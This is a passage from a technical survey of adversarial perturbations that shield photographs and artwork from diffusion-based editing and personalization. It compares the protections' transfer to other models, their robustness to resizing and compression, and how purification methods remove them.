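The next table gives CLIP scores on captions from MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The scale is 100 times larger than Zhuang and colleagues'. The hardened encoders come from the same paper, in which Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tuned them so that a slightly altered prompt gets nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gives the clean prompt.

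| Characters changed | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5, hardened | SDXL | SDXL, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

The second encoder gave SDXL little protection. Changing two characters lowered its score by 7.3 points, compared with 8.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In one case, two changes made Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate a footballer instead of a bear. The attack was weaker on captions from Flickr30k, another photograph collection, where two changes lowered each model's score by about 5.6 points. With two changes on MS-COCO, hardening recovered roughly a quarter to a third of the loss for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about a third for SDXL.

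SDXL's two text encoders are both CLIP models, and the attacker had their weights. Some newer image generators use T5, a different kind of text encoder, and the SDXL results don't show how T5 would respond to such an attack. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that altered prompts hardly changed the average CLIP score of the newer FLUX-1.1-Pro (32.05 before, 32.00 after). But FLUX's robustness score of 94.7% suggests that the scores of individual pictures moved by about 5%, some up and some down. The test also used general variation in the input text, a much weaker challenge than characters chosen to mislead the model's own encoder.

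## Stand-in models and transfer to unseen architectures

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* treats all protection as a transfer problem, because even a protector who guesses the editor's model correctly still has to guess the prompt, guidance strength and mask. A protector who doesn't know the model either can choose a better surrogate, use several surrogates, or train a tool in advance to add perturbations quickly.

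### Choosing one surrogate

Because the denoiser receives the timestep as an input, fixing the timestep at 100 gives a different function from fixing it at 900. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* therefore describes AdvDM, with its random timesteps, as an attack on many surrogates, some better than others. The paper looks for smooth ones. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

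$$\|\nabla L(x_1) - \nabla L(x_2)\|_2 \le \beta\, \|x_1 - x_2\|$$

A theorem adapted from image classification gives a lower bound on the probability that a perturbation works on both the surrogate and the target. The bound rises when $\beta$ falls and when the two models' gradients point in more similar directions. But it exceeds zero only if the cosine similarity of the gradients is above 0.5 for every image and noise sample, so it can help in choosing surrogates but does not predict success.

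The experiments use the average length of the gradient as a proxy for smoothness, which is imperfect because a steep, perfectly straight slope is smooth but has a long gradient. The gradient shrinks at larger timesteps on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, but stays large throughout on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The table shows the FID for edits of 100 images with five prompts each. A higher FID means a stronger attack. All attacks used a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. The encoder attack is Mist without its denoiser loss.

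| Attack | Surrogate | Edited with SD 1.4 | Edited with SD 2.1 | Edited with InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 164 | 196 | 130 |
| Encoder attack | SD 1.4 | 182 | 233 | 156 |
| Encoder attack | SD 2.1 | 182 | 231 | 159 |
| AdvDM | SD 1.4 | 167 | 214 | 180 |
| AdvDM | SD 2.1 | 168 | 206 | 158 |
| AdvDM, timesteps 800 to 900 | SD 1.4 | 203 | 252 | 189 |
| AdvDM, timesteps 800 to 900 | SD 2.1 | 167 | 202 | 161 |

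Against Stable Diffusion 2.1, the restricted AdvDM did much better when computed on version 1.4 than on 2.1 itself. Extra iterations didn't make up for a poor choice of timesteps. On version 1.4, ordinary AdvDM reached only 174 after 1,000 iterations, while the restricted version reached 203 after 40. The edits on Stable Diffusion used a strength of 0.7, so the editor started at around timestep 700 and never ran the timesteps that made the best surrogates.

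The choice of surrogate made almost no difference to the encoder attack, probably because both versions of Stable Diffusion use the same encoder. The result shows that an encoder attack can still work when the denoiser changes, but it gives little evidence about whether the attack would transfer to a different encoder.

The pattern reversed for textual inversion, where perturbations computed at large timesteps were weaker. A protector therefore has to choose between surrogates that suit editing and ones that suit personalization.

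### Several surrogates and meta-learning

With an ensemble, the protector averages the loss over $M$ surrogates and runs PGD on the average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m(x+\delta)$$

Each PGD step then takes $M$ times as much computation. The surrogates' gradients can also have opposite signs. If the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel is 0.3 for the first model and −0.1 for the second, the average is 0.1, so PGD raises the pixel value. This strengthens the attack on the first model but weakens it on the second.

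Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCloak*, use a pool of surrogates to protect faces from DreamBooth. Like Anti-DreamBooth, their method has to deal with a model that changes while it learns from the protected photographs. They treat this as a meta-learning problem, in which the perturbation should still work after the model has trained on it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,g}\left[ L\left(\theta'(\delta),\, g(x+\delta)\right) \right]$$

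Here $\theta$ is a surrogate from the pool, $\theta'(\delta)$ is the same surrogate after a little fine-tuning on the protected photographs, and $g$ is a random image transformation such as blurring, cropping or flipping. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune five copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1-base on clean photographs of the person, stopping each at a different point. For a run of 1,000 steps, these points would be 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000.
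2. Pick one surrogate at random, copy it, and fine-tune the copy for one step on transformed versions of the protected photographs.
3. Transform the protected photographs again and measure the copy's noise-prediction loss on them.
4. Fine-tune the original surrogate for one step on the protected photographs, so that it keeps up with them.
5. Change the photographs to raise the loss from step 3, clip the result to the budget, and return to step 2.

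The gradient in step 5 leaves out the perturbation's effect on the copy's weights to save computation. Liu and colleagues repeat the loop 4,000 times, which takes about three GPU-hours per person.

The five surrogates are checkpoints from the training of one base model, so they share an encoder and a UNet design. They prepare the perturbation for different amounts of fine-tuning, but not for different architectures.

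In the main test, the imitator blurred and cropped the photographs before training. On VGGFace2, the average face-detection confidence for the generated pictures was 0.90 without protection, 0.88 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.43 with MetaCloak. Most of MetaCloak's improvement over Anti-DreamBooth came from the random transformations. Adding only the transformations to Anti-DreamBooth lowered the confidence to 0.52, while adding only the surrogate pool lowered it to 0.79.

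Without the blurring and cropping, MetaCloak's advantage on VGGFace2 was small (0.30 against 0.34), and Anti-DreamBooth had the better identity score. Liu and colleagues say MetaCloak has the better identity score, but their results support this only for CelebA-HQ.

The MetaCloak paper also tested a version of Anti-DreamBooth that uses an ensemble of different diffusion models. With blurring and cropping, the ensemble lowered face-detection confidence on VGGFace2 from 0.88 to 0.80, a slight improvement in protection, but raised it on CelebA-HQ from 0.76 to 0.84. The imitator used Stable Diffusion 2.1-base throughout, so the comparison doesn't test whether the ensemble works on other models, which is its purpose. The only evidence that MetaCloak itself transfers to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 is example pictures for one person.

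### Perturbations trained in advance

A protector can also do the heavy computation before there is a photograph to protect. The simplest way is to train one universal perturbation on many images and add it to every new picture, which is fast but less effective. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) compares such a perturbation with PhotoGuard's encoder attack, using an imitator who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA. The generated pictures had an FID of 207.6 with the universal perturbation and 227.6 with PhotoGuard, where a higher FID means stronger protection.

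The paper's tool, FastProtect, stores 15 perturbations and picks two for each picture. Training starts with three target images whose patterns repeat at low, medium and high rates, then sorts the training pictures into four groups by their latent codes. For each target, the tool learns one general perturbation and four specialized ones, one for each group. The loss pulls a picture's latent code and intermediate encoder features toward the target's. Each perturbation can use up to half the budget, so two added together stay within it.

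To protect a new picture, FastProtect:

1. encodes the picture and picks the target whose latent code has the most similar entropy, a rough measure of how varied the code's values are;
2. finds the group with the most similar latent codes, which determines the specialized perturbation;
3. resizes the general and specialized perturbations to fit the picture and adds them;
4. uses LPIPS to map where the change is most visible, and weakens the perturbation there.

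None of these steps requires a gradient. FastProtect processes a 512 by 512 pixel image in 0.04 seconds on an A100 GPU and 2.9 seconds on a laptop processor (M1 Max), compared with 7 and 370 seconds for PhotoGuard. It uses 1.7 GB of GPU memory.

It is also a grey-box method in Guo and colleagues' sense, because both training and selection use the VAE encoder but not the denoiser. However, the loss on intermediate features requires knowing the encoder's layers.

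Matching the perturbation to the image recovered most of the effectiveness lost with the universal perturbation. Averaging four perturbations gave an FID of 214.5, while choosing one of the four by group gave 225.9. Adding a loss on intermediate features raised the FID to 234.6, and choosing among three targets raised it further to 238.8.

Someone with more time can use FastProtect's result as the starting point for PGD. PhotoGuard's attack needed 100 steps from a clean image to match that result. When it started from FastProtect's result instead, it converged within 25 steps at a clearly higher level of protection.

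*Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* also reports transfer to two other models. On photographs of objects, FastProtect and PhotoGuard had nearly the same FID on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (177.5 and 176.6), and FastProtect did better on SDXL (218.4 and 190.9). The comparison doesn't include unprotected photographs, so it can't show whether either method protected the images on SDXL.

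### A diffusion model that generates perturbations

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) provide that baseline in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*. They train a small diffusion model, which they call the protective diffusion model (PDM), to produce a perturbation for each picture instead of using stored ones.

Its loss starts from the residual $r = \varepsilon_\theta - \varepsilon$, the difference between the predicted and the actual noise. AdvDM makes the residual longer in any direction. Park and colleagues push the residuals of all protected pictures in the same direction, which they take from a target image:

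$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \frac{\langle r_p,\, r_t\rangle}{\|r_t\|_2}$$

Here $r_p$ is the protected picture's residual and $r_t$ is the target's, averaged over 100 combinations of timesteps and noise samples. If $r_t$ is (3, 4) and $r_p$ is (1, 2), the objective is (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2, and it keeps growing as $r_p$ gets longer in the direction of $r_t$. Minimizing the squared distance to $r_t$ would not have this effect, because a residual of (6, 8) is as far from the target as a residual of zero.

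The reasoning is that a model fine-tuned on the protected pictures learns to correct their errors, and if all the errors point the same way, the correction becomes a consistent bias in the pictures it generates. The test results are consistent with this explanation. An untargeted loss produced the longest residual (57.4, against 52.1 for the new loss) but protected faces far less well.

Training has three parts:

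1. Run PGD with this loss on 10,000 faces and paintings, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate.
2. Train PDM to generate similar perturbations from the clean pictures alone.
3. Train PDM further on the loss itself, applying random JPEG compression, resizing or noise so that the perturbations learn to withstand light processing.

Training PDM takes about 34 GPU-hours in total. PDM then protects a picture in 1.04 seconds with 2.8 GB of memory on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, while the PGD attack it learned from takes 10.4 seconds. The time saved makes up for the training time after about 13,000 pictures. Training requires the surrogate's denoiser, so the method is white-box for its developers, but people who only use the finished tool don't need any part of the surrogate.

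Park and colleagues measure protection by multiplying the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by the identity score of those faces. With a perturbation budget of 12/255 and an imitator who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, the score was 0.443 without protection, 0.151 with PhotoGuard and 0.061 with PDM. PDM's perturbations were slightly more visible than the others, but a weaker version, less visible than PhotoGuard's, still lowered the score to 0.084.

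MetaCloak did poorly in this test, scoring 0.331 and taking 1,667 seconds for one picture. It was designed mainly against full fine-tuning, so the use of LoRA here may explain part of the difference. The nine competing methods don't include FastProtect, although Ahn worked on both tools.

### Transfer to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL

To test transfer, Park and colleagues reused the perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and had the imitator fine-tune other models. The table gives the combined face score for ten people, where lower means better protection. ACE is an earlier method that steers the denoiser's prediction toward a target's latent code.

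| Protection | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| AdvDM | 0.343 | 0.367 | 0.696 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| ACE | 0.224 | 0.313 | 0.701 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

The protection remained nearly as strong when transferred to Stable Diffusion 2.1. On SDXL, none of the older methods had a measurable effect, while PDM lowered the score by 30%, compared with 83% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

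SDXL's autoencoder, text encoders and denoiser are all different, and the imitator also had to enlarge the photographs from 512 to 1,024 pixels. The test therefore can't isolate the cause. But PhotoGuard's loss doesn't use the text encoders or the denoiser, so the new autoencoder and the enlargement are the most likely reasons for its failure. PDM's training included resizing, which may have helped it here.

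Guo and colleagues' rescaled scores ranked PCA first on SDXL, but readers can't tell from those scores whether any method still worked there. For personalization, at least, a perturbation made on Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder can lose all its effect on SDXL.

### New denoisers and new autoencoders

An encoder-only attack may still work after a diffusion transformer replaces the UNet, because a new model that keeps the old encoder receives the same altered latent code. The new denoiser may handle that code better or worse than the UNet did, but it too was trained only on ordinary codes.

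A different autoencoder produces a different latent code for the same image. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the surrogate encoder's gradient, so the perturbation affects another encoder only to the extent that the signs of the two gradients agree. If the second encoder's gradient has the same size at every pixel and the signs agree at a share $p$ of pixels, a small step achieves $2p-1$ times the largest possible effect on that encoder. This is a fifth of the full effect at 60% agreement and zero at 50%.

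The formats of the latent codes show how much the autoencoders have changed. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying as Defense*, describe those of two recent editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, they compare with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as follows:

| Model | Reduction in width and height | Channels | Latent code | Total numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
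| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 times | 4 | 64 × 64 × 4 | 16,384 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 8 times | 16 | 64 × 64 × 16 | 65,536 |
| FIBO Edit | 16 times | 48 | 32 × 32 × 48 | 49,152 |

FLUX's latent code has four times as many numbers as Stable Diffusion 1.5's, so a target code made for one doesn't fit the other. The perturbation is a change to pixels, so either encoder can still process the perturbed image. But even a matching format wouldn't guarantee transfer, since PhotoGuard failed on SDXL, whose code has the same four channels and spatial reduction as Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

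A protector can rerun an encoder attack on FLUX's encoder because its weights are available. This doesn't protect pictures already online, whose perturbations stay fixed while the editing models change.

### Making the editor copy the picture

FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit also use the source picture differently. Their transformers process tokens from the text instruction, the picture being generated and the source picture together. In FLUX, each picture token covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512 by 512 picture has 1,024 tokens. The source tokens carry no added noise and are available at every denoising step.

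In each attention layer, every token of the new picture divides its attention among the text, the new picture and the source picture, and the shares sum to 1. An earlier protection called DeContext lowers the source picture's share so that it has little influence on the edit. Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that this attention shifts to the text and the new picture. If the shares are 0.3 for the text, 0.3 for the new picture and 0.4 for the source, removing the source raises the other two to 0.5 each. The model then follows the instruction more freely.

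They tested both directions by changing the attention shares inside FLUX.1 Kontext during generation. When they removed attention to the source in the early layers, the model still produced plausible edits. When they forced all attention onto the source, the output grew closer to the source as they included more layers. With a completely black source, removing attention to it still produced a new picture, while forcing all attention onto it produced a black one.

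Their protection, Copying-as-Defense or CaD, uses a perturbation to produce the second effect. With $m_{b,h,q}$ for the share of attention that token $q$ gives to the source in layer $b$ and attention head $h$, it solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \operatorname{mean}_{h,q}\left(1 - m_{b,h,q}\right)^2$$

Squaring each token's share keeps individual tokens from being neglected in the loss. Two tokens with shares of 1 and 0 have the same average share as two with shares of 0.5, but their average loss is 0.5 rather than 0.25. This matters for full-body photographs, where an average over the whole picture could improve mostly through the background. In one example, the person covered 322 of the 1,024 tokens and the face only 49.

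CaD needs white-box access to the editor, including the exact position of its attention layers. $B$ contains only early layers (the first ten blocks of FLUX.1 Kontext and the first four of FIBO Edit), so the computation can stop there and the gradient passes through the encoder and only part of the denoiser. The attack uses an empty prompt, so it doesn't require guessing the editor's instruction.

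On FLUX, 1,000 steps take 10.8 minutes per picture. After 300 steps, or about 3.2 minutes, CaD did better on full-body photographs than the competing methods did after 800 steps.

### Older protections on the new editors

Abdel Magid and colleagues adapted three other protections to both editors: PhotoGuard's encoder attack, Diff-PGD and DeContext. The PhotoGuard attack uses a grey target and runs on each editor's own encoder. Diff-PGD raises the denoiser's error in reproducing an edit of the clean picture.

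They protected 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body photographs with a budget of 12/255 and tried 15 edits on each. A vision-language model judged whether each edit succeeded. The table gives the edits' success rate, where lower means better protection.

| Protection | FLUX, portraits | FLUX, full body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full body | Minutes per picture on FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
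| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% | – |
| PhotoGuard | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Diff-PGD | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% | 16.6 |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% | 16.4 |
| CaD | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% | 10.8 |

PhotoGuard attacked the right encoder, so its failure can't be a transfer problem. The failure is also surprising, because these editors, like InstructPix2Pix, receive the source picture without added noise, and Zhang and colleagues' encoder attack had worked well on InstructPix2Pix. On full-body photographs edited with FLUX, PhotoGuard reduced the similarity between the original and edited faces from 0.78 to 0.57, which made the person less recognizable but didn't prevent the edit.

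Encoder-only attacks may still work on these editors, because the test included only the grey target, not PCA's all-zero target or an attack on the variance. PhotoGuard's perturbation was also much fainter than the others at the same budget, with an LPIPS of 0.12 on full-body photographs for FLUX, compared with 0.39 for CaD. CaD's more visible perturbation gave much stronger protection on FLUX, but Diff-PGD did better on FIBO's full-body photographs.

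Hiding the source picture can apparently work on FLUX, depending on the layers, so the case against it is weaker than Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest. When they reversed CaD's loss to reduce attention in the same early layers, 80.7% of edits still succeeded. DeContext, which reduces attention in later layers, lowered the rate to 24.9% on the same photographs.

CaD aims for copying, but its outputs must be damaged copies at best. A faithful copy would keep the person's face, yet face similarity on FLUX was only 0.33 for portraits and 0.27 for full-body photographs. The failed edits on FIBO also often contained visible artifacts.

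Abdel Magid and colleagues don't report testing whether a perturbation made for one editor works on the other. They also didn't test whether CaD survives compression or resizing.

### Online services

MetaCloak tested its protection by uploading clean and protected photographs to Replicate, an online service that trains DreamBooth models for customers, without knowing how the service would process them. Protecting the photographs lowered the face-detection score from 98.9% to 21.8% with full fine-tuning, but had only a limited effect with LoRA.

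The Replicate result is evidence that a perturbation can survive an unknown training pipeline. But none of the transfer results above, including this one, comes from a closed commercial editor, so they don't show whether a perturbation made on an open model would spoil an edit there. Such an editor may use an autoencoder that the protector has never seen, and a change of autoencoder is probably what defeated PhotoGuard on SDXL.

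## Resizing, purification and hardened encoders

Even when the protector attacks the right encoder, the picture may change before it reaches that encoder. Websites compress photographs, editing software shrinks them, and some people deliberately try to remove the adversarial noise. Someone editing the picture can also replace the encoder. Encoder-only attacks are especially vulnerable to these changes because they depend on how one small network responds to exact pixel values.

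### Why ordinary processing weakens a perturbation

PGD chooses a direction for each pixel value separately, so neighbouring pixels often move in opposite directions. Suppose software shrinks a photograph to a quarter of its width and height by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. If the perturbation moves each pixel by 16 in a random direction, the changes within a block mostly cancel, and the averaged pixel typically moves by about 4. If all 16 pixels move the same way, the averaged pixel moves by the full 16. Blurring also averages neighbouring pixels, so it removes fine patterns and keeps coarse ones.

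JPEG compression represents each 8-by-8 pixel block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds fine patterns more heavily because people notice them less. If it rounds one pattern's strength to the nearest multiple of 20, a perturbation that raises the strength from 3 to 8 disappears, since both values round to 0.

Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested compression and resizing together. They protected 100 portraits, compressed them with JPEG at quality 75, halved their width and height, and fed them to Hallo, a diffusion model that turns a portrait and a voice recording into a video of the person talking. The FID between videos from protected portraits and videos from clean ones fell from 272.9 to 127.4 for PhotoGuard and from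 277.8 to 125.5 for Mist. Compression and resizing probably account for part of the remaining difference, so the fall in FID may understate how much of their effect the perturbations lost.

FaceLock, which protects portraits against diffusion editing, weakened less. The LPIPS between edits of protected and clean portraits fell only from 0.383 to 0.349. DF-RAP, which protects against an older type of face editor, accounts for the compression used by social networks, but it still lost most of its effect when resizing followed compression, with SSIM rising from 0.513 to 0.881.

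### Protecting every scale at once

A phone photograph often has 12 megapixels, while current editing models work at between 0.25 and about 4 megapixels. The software therefore first shrinks each side of the photograph by a factor the protector doesn't know, roughly 1.7 to 7. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem with a method called SRIM. Like the Posterior Collapse Attack, earlier work also led by Guo, SRIM needs only the VAE encoder.

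The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the loss over random transformations $g$ of the protected picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[ L(g(x+\delta)) \right]$$

MetaCloak's random blurring and cropping follow the same idea. For resizing, $g$ shrinks the picture by a random factor. The drawback is that a good average can hide a factor at which the protection fails. SRIM instead raises the smallest effect over the whole range. With $R_s$ for shrinking by a factor $s$, it measures the relative change in the latent code and solves

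$$D_s(\delta) = \frac{\|\mathcal{E}(R_s(x+\delta)) - \mathcal{E}(R_s x)\|_2}{\|\mathcal{E}(R_s x)\|_2}, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \min_{s} \; D_s(\delta)$$

Computing $D_s$ for every factor at every step would take too long, so SRIM uses one factor per step:

1. Calculate the range of likely factors from the photograph's size, and spread a few anchor factors over it. A 12-megapixel photograph gets six.
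2. Pick an anchor. After trying each one once, SRIM favours those where the latent code has recently changed least.
3. Shrink the picture by approximately that factor, using a randomly chosen resizing filter, and encode it.
4. Take a PGD step on the full-size perturbation to increase $D_s$, and update the anchor's running average $r_k$.

The probability of picking anchor $k$ is proportional to $e^{-r_k/0.1}$, so an anchor with an average of 1.4 is about seven times as likely to be picked as one with an average of 1.6.

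In a linear approximation, Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on what any perturbation can achieve across a range of factors. Let $\rho_s$ be the squared latent change at factor $s$, as a share of the largest possible value at that factor alone. Then

$$\min_s \rho_s \le \frac{C}{\ln(s_{\max}/s_{\min})}$$

where $C$ depends on which pattern sizes affect the latent code. If the ratio between the largest and smallest factor grows from 4 to 16, the bound halves. Covering more factors weakens the protection at each one, but only slowly.

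### How well scale-robust protection works

The main test used 160 photographs with a median of 11.3 megapixels, two editing instructions and a budget of 4/255. The table gives the LPIPS between edits of the protected and clean photographs at the shrinking factor where each protection was weakest. Higher values mean stronger protection. "1 MP" means the protector computed the perturbation on a copy of about one megapixel and then enlarged the perturbation. Mist uses only its encoder loss here.

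| Protection | FLUX.2-klein 4B | FLUX.2-klein 9B | FLUX.2-dev | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, 1 MP | 0.077 | 0.082 | – | 0.107 |
| PCA, 1 MP | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.115 |
| Mist, 1 MP | 0.097 | 0.096 | – | 0.129 |
| PhotoGuard with EOT | 0.171 | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.163 |
| PCA with EOT | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.174 |
| Mist with EOT | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.183 |
| SRIM's loss with EOT | 0.382 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.250 |
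| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.450 | 0.386 | 0.269 |

EOT roughly doubled the worst-case effect of the older attacks on FLUX.2. SRIM did much better, but most of its lead over Mist with EOT comes from its loss rather than its choice of factors. On FLUX.2-klein 4B, the new loss raised the score from 0.192 to 0.382, and SRIM's choice of factors added 0.081. But the loss alone scored only 0.075 when computed at one megapixel. The gain from the choice of factors comes mostly from spreading anchors over the whole range, which gives the extremes as much weight as the middle. Favouring the weakest anchors made little difference. In a test on 40 of the photographs, SRIM scored 0.398 when it favoured them and 0.406 when it picked all anchors about equally often, compared with 0.360 for its loss with EOT.

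SRIM's loss has no target image, like that of Zhang and colleagues' untargeted encoder attack, which failed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but worked on InstructPix2Pix. The FLUX.2 editors, like InstructPix2Pix, condition the edit on the source picture's latent code, which may be why an untargeted attack works on them too. The FLUX.2 results are more encouraging for encoder-only attacks than PhotoGuard's failure on FLUX.1 Kontext. But LPIPS measures only how much the edit changed, so the results don't show how often SRIM stopped an edit from following its instruction.

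The Posterior Collapse Attack baseline in the SRIM paper may be weaker than it should be. The paper describes the attack as ascending the posterior-collapse loss, which matches PCA+, but PCA− changed edits more in the original tests.

SRIM's perturbations are also more visible than most others at the same budget. At one megapixel, the LPIPS between protected and clean photographs was 0.207 for SRIM, 0.153 for Mist with EOT and 0.067 for PhotoGuard with EOT. The greater visibility doesn't explain all of SRIM's lead, because SRIM still scored 0.341 against 0.159 for the best older method when Guo and colleagues compared methods at an equal visibility of 0.10.

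Compression remains a serious weakness. In a smaller test with 40 photographs on FLUX.2-klein, JPEG at quality 75 reduced SRIM's worst-case score from 0.398 to 0.150, and a combination of noise and compression reduced it to 0.077. Mist with EOT fell from 0.166 to 0.101 with JPEG and 0.070 with the combination, which nearly eliminated SRIM's advantage. A light blur only reduced SRIM's score to 0.284.

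SRIM takes 176 seconds for a 17-megapixel photograph on an L40S, a data-centre graphics processor. The older attacks take 134 to 150 seconds with EOT and 59 seconds at one megapixel. A single perturbation works for all three FLUX.2 editors because they share an autoencoder. InstructPix2Pix has a different autoencoder, so the protector needs to run the attack again on its encoder.

### Artists' tools and deliberate purification

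Purification tries to restore the original picture. Many purifiers rebuild the image with a model trained on ordinary pictures, in the hope that it leaves out the perturbation. Rebuilding can also lose or change real detail, so purifiers must balance removing the perturbation against preserving that detail.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether purification defeats Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures from each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Crowd workers then compared imitations from models trained on protected art with those from models trained on unprotected art. Workers would prefer the imitation from protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

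The most effective of the four purification methods, built from ready-made image tools, had a median rate above 40% for all three protections. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). This matters because Glaze's developers had criticized an earlier purifier, IMPRESS, for working poorly on artists the model hadn't already learned.

Glaze was weaker than expected even without purification. Crowd workers preferred the imitation from protected art 30% of the time, although Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues trace the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software and its settings, which artists can't control.

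The researchers also report that picking the best of the four methods for each prompt beat imitation from unprotected art. That comparison favours the imitator, because the baseline allowed only one attempt per prompt. The crowd workers were not professional artists, and most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part.

Glaze and Mist both received major updates after the user study, but Hönig and colleagues found that the 2.0 versions did not stop their methods. They had told the developers their results before publication, and Glaze responded with version 2.1, which its developers say protects against the specific attacks in the paper. But an update can't protect copies people have already downloaded, and an imitator can wait for a better purifier.

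### Purify Once, Edit Freely

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (March 2026), Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested purifiers that use a different model from the one the protector attacked. They tested six protections: PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, Xue and colleagues' shortcut, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, which was designed for inpainting. They computed the perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model with a budget of 16/255. The test covered 2,100 edits.

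The purifier EditorClean builds on FLUX.1-fill-dev, an inpainting model with a diffusion transformer. It was trained on public pictures with random noise, without any protected images. The table gives the PSNR between edits of protected pictures and edits of the clean originals. A higher value means less protection remains.

| Protection | Not purified, 16/255 | JPEG, 16/255 | EditorClean, 16/255 | JPEG, 8/255 | EditorClean, 8/255 |
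|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 16.39 | 17.52 | 18.41 | 19.38 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 16.32 | 17.87 | 18.40 | 19.39 |
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 16.27 | 18.53 | 17.99 | 19.39 |
| Xue's shortcut | 16.03 | 16.98 | 19.14 | 19.08 | 19.42 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 18.35 | 19.32 | 20.31 | 19.43 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 16.94 | 19.35 | 19.57 | 19.68 |

EditorClean changes pictures even when they contain no perturbation. Edits of clean pictures that had passed through it had a PSNR of 19.58, which is roughly the best it could achieve on protected pictures. By this standard, it removed almost all the protection from AdvPaint, DiffusionGuard and the shortcut at 16/255. PhotoGuard and Mist, which pull the latent code toward a target, resisted it best, but they also left some of the most visible distortions in the protected pictures. At 8/255, they resisted it no better than the others.

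JPEG compression did surprisingly well at the smaller budget. It beat EditorClean on DiffusionGuard and almost matched it on AdvPaint, probably because it damages the picture less. Clean pictures had a PSNR of 22.23 after compression.

A mismatch between encoders can help the editor. The protector fitted the perturbation to another network, so a purifier with a different encoder may treat the pattern as ordinary noise and remove it. The editor can then put the cleaned picture into Stable Diffusion, the model that the protector attacked. The results for IMPRESS fit this explanation, since it relies on Stable Diffusion's own autoencoder. It handled clean pictures well (20.79) but lowered PhotoGuard's score from 14.66 to 14.33. Zhao and colleagues instead blame excessive noise and errors that build up over repeated encoding and decoding.

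Changing only the editing model had little effect. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, unpurified PhotoGuard pictures scored 14.20, slightly lower than on version 1.5, so the protection transferred well. One would expect this if the two versions share an encoder.

A transformer can also purify images whose protections were made for another transformer rather than a UNet. Zhao and colleagues recomputed three protections on Step1X-Edit, an editor with a diffusion transformer, and purified the images with EditorClean. This raised the PSNR from 20.13 to 22.57 for PhotoGuard and from 17.74 to 22.95 for Mist. Two transformers can evidently differ enough for this kind of purification to work.

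Purification also largely restored personalization. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned with DreamBooth on pictures protected by PhotoGuard, its generated pictures had an FID of 200.9. Purifying the training pictures first lowered the FID to 141.8, compared with 135.7 for unprotected training pictures. For Mist, purification lowered the FID from 176.1 to 137.9.

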